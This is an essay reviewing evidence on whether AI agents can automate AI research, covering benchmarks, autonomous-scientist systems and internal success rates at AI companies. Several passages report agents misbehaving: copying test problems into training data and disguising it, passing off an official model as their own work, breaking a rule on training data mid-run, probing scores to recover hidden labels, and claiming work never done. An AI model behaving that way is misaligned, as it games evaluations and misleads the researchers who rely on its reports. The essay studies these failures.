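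Both the model and the scaffold affected the scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold but only 7.7% in OpenCode, a general one. Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Anthropic's scaffold. Several models that do well on other benchmarks, including Kimi K2 Thinking, barely improved the small models. General ability may carry over to post-training less reliably than one might expect, but these models ran in OpenCode, which may have held them back too.

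Future PostTrainBench scores may be weaker evidence of transfer because agents may have practised post-training or may use scaffolds designed with the benchmark in mind. Scores were also weaker evidence for the agents that had practised on Kaggle competitions. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of tasks for training models to do post-training, and lists several scaffolds that others have built with PostTrainBench in mind.

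Agents also broke the rules. Opus 4.6, which had the best score, also had the most flagged violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of the model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's models to generate training data, but used them for that purpose about four and a half hours later. By then the instruction was probably no longer in the text the model could see. A rule against some kind of AI research could fail in the same way during a long task, even if the model would follow it at the start.

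### Inventing methods or tuning them

An agent can get a better score on one benchmark without finding a better way to train models. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to test directly whether agents can find better methods, using 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics and weather forecasting. In each task, the agent has to improve one component, such as the optimiser. It sees the code of at least three human methods, including the best one the researchers could reproduce. It can't edit the scoring program, change the length of training or exceed a limit on model size. Without that limit, some agents beat the best human method just by making the network bigger.

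The new method also has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. In each setting, the method scores 0 on a measure if it matches the worst human method and 50 if it matches the best. The task score is the geometric mean across settings, which penalises a method that works in only some of them. For example, scores of 60, 60 and 10 give a task score of 33, while their ordinary average is 43.

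The best human methods averaged 42.6 on this scale, which is below 50 because different methods are best in different settings. Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Lyu and colleagues describe agents as far from reliably surpassing human methods, and the averages support this. But each agent could test its work only three times per task, and Opus 4.6 beat the human average in robotics (45.6 to 41.7) and in optimisation and theory (50.1 to 41.3). The models also date from early 2026 and are older than those that did best on the optimiser track.

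Lyu and colleagues then told agents to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. This raised the weaker models' scores but left those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about the same, so the gap in scores between tuning and inventing may be closing as models improve. However, experts who read the agents' work found that most of the supposedly new methods recombined parts of the human ones, and that the few original components usually came with no explanation of why they should help.

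Extra knowledge, whether from web search, textbook material or explanations from the original papers, brought only modest gains. More computing helped on the easier tasks, but the gains soon stopped. In one experiment, an evolutionary search much like AlphaEvolve's received scores from only two of three settings. Its results held up or improved in those two settings but got worse in the third.

The agents were also poor at deciding which experiments to run. On five language-model pretraining tasks, Lyu and colleagues let them trade two full-size trial runs for more runs that were smaller and shorter, which is closer to how researchers at AI companies work. Four of the five models did worse with this option, even though they could still have spent the budget on full-size runs. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget.

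## Whole research projects: replicating papers, writing papers and choosing ideas

The speedrun and MLS-Bench give an agent a number to improve, but much research has no such number until someone decides what to measure. To test more of the research process, researchers have had agents replicate published papers, write new ones and propose ideas for people to carry out. This work is harder to grade because a person or another model has to judge it.

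### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

In *PaperBench*, which OpenAI released in April 2025, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues test whether an agent can repeat a machine-learning paper's experiments without seeing the original code. They chose 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading conference. The agent reads a paper, writes all the code and submits a script that runs the experiments. OpenAI then runs the script on a fresh computer, which makes it easier to spot results that the agent typed in instead of computing.

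A paper has too many results for a single pass mark, so the graders use a tree of criteria. The top of the tree is the whole paper, and the branches below it are the paper's main contributions. These divide again and again until each criterion is something an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 criteria, and one of each paper's authors helped to write its tree. Each criterion is pass or fail and belongs to one of three types:

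- *Code development*: the code appears to implement something correctly.
- *Execution*: a particular experiment ran.
- *Result match*: the results agree with the paper's.

The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with a weight of 3 and a minor one with a weight of 1, each with one criterion of each type. An agent writes and runs the code for the main experiment but gets the wrong result, and writes the code for the minor one but can't run it. It scores 2/3 on the main experiment and 1/3 on the minor one, or (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 4 = 58% overall. An agent can therefore score more than half without reproducing any results.

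Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so OpenAI had its o3-mini model do the grading for about $66 per attempt. On attempts that people had also graded, o3-mini scored 0.83 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

The best model in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. A scaffold that kept the models from stopping early raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%. OpenAI also recruited eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. As on RE-Bench, the model was ahead at first, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

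Current scores depend heavily on the version of the test. A cheaper version, Code-Dev, checks only the code, without running it. In 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on it. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in August 2026 that Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.5% and Fable 5 88.8%.

Scores on the full test are much lower. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 33.7% for its own best agent. These models are older than the ones Qwen tested, and a different model graded them, so the gap between the two versions of the test may be smaller than it looks. But writing plausible code for a paper is evidently much easier than reproducing its results.

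The scaffold can also matter a lot. The agent that scored 33.7% ran on GLM-5, which scored only 22.6% with a simple scaffold. The better scaffold kept plans, logs and records of failures in files that later steps could consult, so the agent could build on its earlier work.

Rerunning a paper's published code is easier still. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents have reached the ceiling of CORE-Bench, which tests this skill.

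### The AI Scientist and its reviewers

An agent that replicates a paper already knows that the idea was worth testing. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, has to come up with the idea too. *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented it as the first system to automate the whole research process in machine learning, able to produce hundreds of "medium-quality" papers in a week. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe both versions of the system, which work in four steps:

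1. The model builds up a list of ideas within a given field, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. It searches the literature and drops ideas that are too similar to existing papers.
2. It runs the experiments. The first version starts from a working program that a person has supplied. The second writes its own program and then uses tree search to tune the settings, carry out the main experiments and test which parts of the method matter.
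3. It writes the paper from its notes and plots, and searches for work to cite.
4. It reviews the paper five times and combines the reviews into a decision to accept or reject.

Sakana submitted three papers by the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three papers tested an extra training penalty meant to help a language model generalise, and reported a negative result. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) says reviewers scored this paper 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it, but Sakana withdrew it, as planned. The other two papers weren't good enough to be accepted.

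The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and Sakana's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking among other things that the code did what the idea called for. They didn't edit the papers, but they supplied some of the judgement the system was supposed to have. Yamada and colleagues say the system's common faults include code that fails to implement the main idea, naive ideas, weak methods and invented citations.

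Yamada and colleagues also found that newer models wrote better papers in the same scaffold, which suggests that general improvements in models carry over to this work. However, the grades came from Sakana's automated reviewer, which is lenient. It accepted about 45% of the papers that a conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an experiment at the NeurIPS conference.

Peer review has its own problems as a test of AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that generating papers costs little money, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These objections also apply to Zochi, Intology's AI system, which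 had a paper accepted at the ACL 2025 main conference. People helped prepare that paper and reply to its reviewers.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test that avoids some of these problems. They gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model for tabular data can detect that new data differ from the data it has seen. The agent, Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for GPUs.

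The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with.

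The agents made poor decisions about what to do with their hypotheses. They rejected promising ones after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. They seem to have had trouble telling which objections were fatal, because the reviews listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a related finding that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

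The researchers gave the agents a little help by fixing a bug in the scaffold, extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable draft. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the scaffold probably wasn't the main cause.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may also have preferred their own approaches. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. They don't expect progress on easily checked tasks to lead to an intelligence explosion. Still, two different models made much the same mistakes, and the graders thought neither paper was close to acceptable.

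### Agents that did better than researchers

Agents do much better when someone has already worked out how to measure success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Opus 4.6 agents a problem from alignment research: how to train a strong model using only the often mistaken labels of a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is

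(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

so a student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct labels scores 1. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Part of that lead came from exploiting the test. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, which let them keep lucky runs. They also worked out some of the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Their best method worked on two other kinds of data, but another method worked on only one. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

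A later study is the strongest evidence so far that agents can carry a project from a stated problem to a useful finding. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would correct ten faults in small language models, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey written by other agents, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator.

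The evaluator scored the method on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents couldn't copy a stronger model's answers or train on the benchmarks, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

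Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

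The study also tested the value of human direction more fairly. In 30 runs, the agents began with a researcher's idea and could abandon it after giving it a fair try, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. By contrast, Wen and colleagues had found that their agents improved faster and ended with a better score when each was assigned a different starting direction, because otherwise they all converged on a few methods. Assigning different human ideas didn't help Chen and colleagues' agents, which used a newer model and had the survey to read. Either might explain the difference.

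People still did much of the work. They chose the ten faults, checked that the benchmarks measured them, set the rules and built the evaluator. The agents also relied on published research. For the fault of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods built on a single earlier approach. Cheating was rare, with 39 confirmed cases among 1,601 methods, and in most of these an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

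Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to AI improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the two versions may differ more in other respects.

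### Rating ideas before and after the experiments

Agents that can try 150 methods don't have to be good at predicting which ones will work. Experiments on ideas alone test that skill more directly.

Early studies found that experts often rated AI-written research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. Si and colleagues tested whether such ideas lead to better research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who carried them out without knowing in advance how they would turn out. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes in the ratings:

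| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 on average and that of the human ideas at 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. That final difference could be due to chance, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that they were worse than the human ideas.

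The results also reflect badly on human judgement, since the reviewers who overrated the AI ideas were experts. People can't easily tell from a proposal whether an idea will work, so a model doesn't need to be very good at this to match them. The ideas also came from a model that is now well over a year old.

Other researchers have asked models to predict which of two machine-learning ideas will do better on a benchmark. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. Both models were good at coding and science by the standards of the time, but those skills did not carry over to this task.

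Training may be able to supply it. The same researchers trained a system for the task and also tested it on unpublished projects. A paper by another group, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that even small models can learn to make such predictions, and that the predictions are robust to rewording or reordering the ideas.

The London company Inherent has trained an agent, Faraday, to choose experiments. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 tasks based on 100 papers, in which the agent must recreate a missing graph by running the experiments behind it. Faraday plans the work, and GPT-5.5 writes the code in Codex. According to Inc. Russia, Inherent rewarded Faraday for good experimental design as well as matching results, and it outscored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on these tasks. Since GPT-5.5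 wrote Faraday's code, the lead over GPT-5.5 working alone probably came from better planning. But this is the company's own test, and replication requires only part of the judgement that new research does.

### Is judgement the part that doesn't transfer?

General training plausibly gives a model the engineering skills for AI research but not the judgement. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents did all the engineering but failed on the decisions. In 2025, strong general models couldn't predict which ideas would work. People at OpenAI still took most of the credit for the key ideas behind its latest models, according to the technology site iXBT (2026).

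However, this would be a failure of transfer only if models had good judgement in other fields, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they do. Inc. Russia reports on a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine models, including Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked on 15 open problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions set by the scientists who had supplied the problems. GPT-6 Astra, which graded the papers, found breaches of scientific integrity in 114 of them, most often a model claiming to have done work it hadn't. But GPT-6 Astra was grading its own papers as well as those of other models, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

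Agents have had similar trouble in astronomy. iXBT's report on *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes agents trying to reproduce a published distance of about 2.70 kiloparsecs. Twelve reasonable analyses gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53, and only one matched. The paper stated the correction needed to get the right answer, but the agents didn't realise it mattered until they saw its effect on the results.

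The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight projects, mostly in biology, in which agents updated or rewrote scientific programs. One set of tools became more than 60 times faster, but the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

These tests used different tasks and graders, so they can't show whether models have better judgement in one science than in another. But they suggest the weakness is general. If so, training that improves a model's judgement in chemistry could well improve its judgement in machine learning too, and today's gap would not be a lasting barrier between the two fields.

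Machine learning research may also be easier to do without good judgement. Wen and colleagues question "whether we need taste or just diversity", and their agents' results support them for problems where experiments take little compute. The 150 or so attempts in Chen and colleagues' study would take only about 75 hours of training on a single GPU, but a biologist who has to grow cells for each experiment can't make that many attempts so quickly.

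A company choosing a method for its next large training run can't either. Suppose 5% of the ideas one researcher picks succeed, compared with 15% for a researcher with better judgement. On average, the first needs 20 attempts to find an idea that works and the second needs about seven. If each attempt takes half an hour, better judgement saves less than seven hours. If each takes a week on thousands of chips, it saves about three months and most of the cost.

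## Work inside OpenAI and Google: success rates on researchers' real tasks

Nearly every test so far has used tasks prepared for an AI to attempt. OpenAI and Google have also measured how often agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. These success rates are more direct evidence on whether models' skills are useful for AI research as companies do it, but they are harder to interpret because the tasks change from month to month and many have no program to score them.

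### How OpenAI graded its researchers' requests

OpenAI published two accounts of what its researchers asked coding agents such as Codex to do and whether the agents succeeded. The first, published in September 2026, gives success rates from January to July. The second, *The jagged frontier*, was published in November and extends the figures to October.

OpenAI had an AI agent classify these requests by estimating how long each task would have taken a person and looking for evidence of how it turned out. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down. The classifier might estimate three hours for the task and count it as a success if the run later returned to normal speed.

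OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. It also dropped any point on its chart of success over time that was based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The first exclusion probably matters more, because it probably underrepresents work that depends on judgement. It is easy to tell whether a program runs, but nobody may ever establish whether a suggested experiment was a good one. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

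In the September account, a task could count as successful even if people stepped in. Over the previous six months, they had done so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own.

### What agents could do by October

Agents' unaided success rates rose a great deal in seven months, according to OpenAI:

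| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent in October was therefore more likely to finish a four-to-eight-hour task than an agent in March was to finish a task half as long.

The rates also varied with the kind of work. iXBT gives two of these rates, one for technical questions and one for environments. An environment is a task with its scoring, used to train or test a model.

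| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

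OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite these failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. The average researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports another poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

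An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using, because a failed attempt may waste only a few minutes of the researcher's time. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once. If each attempt at a task has a 46% chance of success and attempts are independent, there is a 71% chance that at least one of two attempts works. But the researcher still has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and according to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

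### Who had the main ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, although models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

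The change in pretraining is interesting because the two models were released only a couple of months apart. But it is weak evidence, since it rests on a few people's recollections, and someone who has talked a problem through with an agent for a week may not know which ideas were their own.

OpenAI's usage records and the researchers' own accounts both suggest that people still mostly decide what to work on. In September, very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, while research and infrastructure code, technical help and monitoring had all grown. Researchers also thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, though one pretraining researcher had no confidence that this advantage would last.

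### Faster tasks and faster research

Like OpenAI, Google has measured how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside the company. It published the results in October, in the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes this part as a new assessment of how far Google DeepMind has automated its own machine-learning research. Google's chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show whether success rates have changed over time.

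Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, though some components of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. Both can be true because the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law), and the company still has to wait for computing power and for people's decisions.

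OpenAI was more positive, saying that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but its evidence is mostly about activity. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may not have caused all of the increase. Researchers were asking for help less often on one of the main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. This suggests that agents had removed a source of delay, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model would arrive.

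OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index is the closest thing to a measure of research output. iXBT reports that the best models had gained 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. More computing power could account for some of the difference. If the doubling in agents' success rates had doubled the pace of research, one would expect a much larger difference.

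### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used these figures to criticise the charts behind many forecasts of rapid AI progress. By his estimate, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted in the AI's favour to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

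For comparison, Naam estimated the time horizons that the benchmarks would predict, using the rule of thumb that an 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index. The predictions were 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, which implies horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast in which AI soon automates AI research, was off by a factor of more than 100.

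Some of this gap could come from the rule of thumb, because small errors in it compound. For a model 20 points above the last one METR could measure well, the rule predicts a horizon 16 times as long. If a doubling really takes six points instead of five, the horizon is only 10 times as long. But extrapolation can't explain the whole gap, because METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview early in 2026, already 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

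Naam also argued that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by only about a year and a half. If performance on real work improves much more slowly than that, the benchmarks are of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do a researcher's job.

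OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve relates success to task length through a horizon and a slope, so two success rates are enough to fix it. Treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are shaky, because they come from extending a curve based on tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Still, they suggest how Naam can be right about slow growth even though OpenAI's success rates doubled. The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moved, because agents got much better at long tasks but didn't become reliable at short ones, which made the curve flatter.

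The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. METR's 27-hour horizon for the best public models, measured at 50% success, is about 12 times the 50% horizon in the table. Naam's 33-fold gap is therefore partly due to measuring at 80% success. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised should care about the 80% figure or a stricter one, but a researcher who checks the work and can run four attempts at once may care more about the 50% figure.

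In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* (2026), Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against people who expect powerful AI soon. They expect it because METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index and RE-Bench scores have all risen exponentially. The chart is a good reason not to treat those scores as a measure of real work, but it is weaker evidence that progress is slow, since the 50% time horizon at OpenAI also seems to be growing exponentially.

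### Whose hours count

METR's contractors, who were new to its code, took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. At that rate, a task that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might take one of these contractors between 80 minutes and about five hours. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast as the people in the benchmarks, but points out that the gaps are larger, at 33 and 41 times. Dividing by ten still leaves gaps of about three and four times.

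At 50% success, a 12-fold gap could disappear if the classifier estimated how long OpenAI's own staff would take. If its estimates were for an ordinary programmer, the correction doesn't apply.

The classifier's time estimates could also be wrong. An error as large as the one METR corrected in Claude Opus 4.6's estimates for the NanoGPT speedrun would turn OpenAI's 16 minutes into 25. METR's own conventions for timing people matter less, though METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, says that different conventions could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

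Correcting for expertise makes the two measurements easier to compare, but it doesn't change how useful the agents are to OpenAI. An engineer who has worked on a system for two years knows why a strange-looking setting is there and which test always fails, while an agent new to the system has to find this out, as a new contractor would. If the engineer can do the job in 16 minutes, an agent that can do it saves 16 minutes of the engineer's time, however long the contractor would have needed.

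### Harder requests and vague ones

As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, so the overall success rate would understate the improvement. Suppose agents' success rises from 40% to 60% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones, while difficult tasks go from 20% to 70% of requests. The overall rate rises only from 34% to 39%, although the agents improved by 20 points on both kinds of task. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work more often.

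Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since one three-hour task can be much harder than another. The bias could also go the other way, because researchers learn what agents are good at and may stop asking for things that never work. That would raise the success rate without any change in the model. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate might explain part of the rise. The company could test this by keeping a sample of old requests and running each new model on all of them.

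Vague requests are a particular problem for a measure based on 80% success. If 20% of requests are impossible or too unclear to carry out, even a perfect agent can only just reach 80%. Naam allowed for this and says it doesn't change the main conclusions. The rough curve for October supports that up to a point. If a tenth of requests were hopeless, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16, and if a fifth were, it would be about 44 minutes, which is still only about a twelfth of the nine hours that the benchmarks predict.

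An experienced colleague could often handle a vague request by guessing what the researcher meant, or by asking. Current models can be surprisingly bad at this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wants. An agent that fails for this reason has failed at part of the job, so leaving the request out of the figures would overstate its success rate.

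Hopeless requests and experts' speed could together account for most of the 80% gap. The 12-fold difference that remains after correcting for hopeless requests is within the range by which METR's staff outpaced its contractors. But both corrections are uncertain. Only hopeless requests and timing errors are measurement faults, while unfamiliarity with a company's code and trouble with unclear instructions are real weaknesses in the agents.

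Benchmarks are likely to miss these weaknesses because, as METR explains in the same note, any task that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To write a gradable test that doesn't overstate real performance, METR would have to make more realistic tasks than the companies make for training. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, that their goals may change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

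### Uneven success and one general skill

One general skill could underlie AI research despite the gap of 54 percentage points in success rates between monitoring training runs and writing serving code. Success also depends on a task's difficulty, and even a good mathematician solves more easy problems than hard ones. The tasks may also differ in length, since checking on a run is presumably quicker than changing the software that serves a model to millions of people.

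The success rates for both lengths of task rose between March and October, which either general ability or direct training could explain. It would be more informative to know whether the rates for different kinds of work rise together, because direct training on serving code might raise only the rate for serving code.

OpenAI found that agents did better on communication tasks than on coding tasks. Direct training alone might predict the opposite, because code is easier to check automatically and so better suited to reinforcement learning. Some of the gap may come from grading, since a slightly muddled summary can still pass as a success, while a similar flaw in code makes it crash.

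Agents' weakness at serving code is especially surprising because GPT-5.6's kernels had helped cut OpenAI's serving costs. But a kernel is small and precisely specified, and its speed is easy to measure. The rest of a serving system is a large body of private code where changing one part can break another. This difference suggests that agents struggle less with the subject than with the size of the system and the lack of a clear test. Epoch AI similarly contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

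The low score for building environments may matter more for self-improvement, because developers use these environments to teach models new skills through reinforcement learning. An agent that could build good ones unaided could help train its successor in almost anything. To build one, the agent has to decide what a good test would be, rather than pass an existing one. METR's task of designing evaluations requires the same skill, and models did badly on that too.

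Most of these difficulties have little to do with AI as a subject. A drug company's software is also large, private and poorly documented, and its chemists also ask for things they haven't fully thought through. A model that learned to cope with such conditions there would probably be more useful at OpenAI too. However, a model can't learn OpenAI's own systems from general training in science. It can learn them from OpenAI's code and records, or by working there long enough if it can remember what it learns.

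## Work inside Anthropic: whether AI has sped up the making of AI

Agents can complete more of a company's research tasks without its next model arriving any sooner. At Anthropic, METR tried to measure the pace of progress itself. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup was probably due to AI.

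METR's staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what they saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated how much AI helped them. METR also held about 15 interviews and relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work.

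In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material, which they do. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the missing parts include estimates of how much training had sped up, forecasts for future models, and a breakdown of how much progress came from computing power, data and algorithms.

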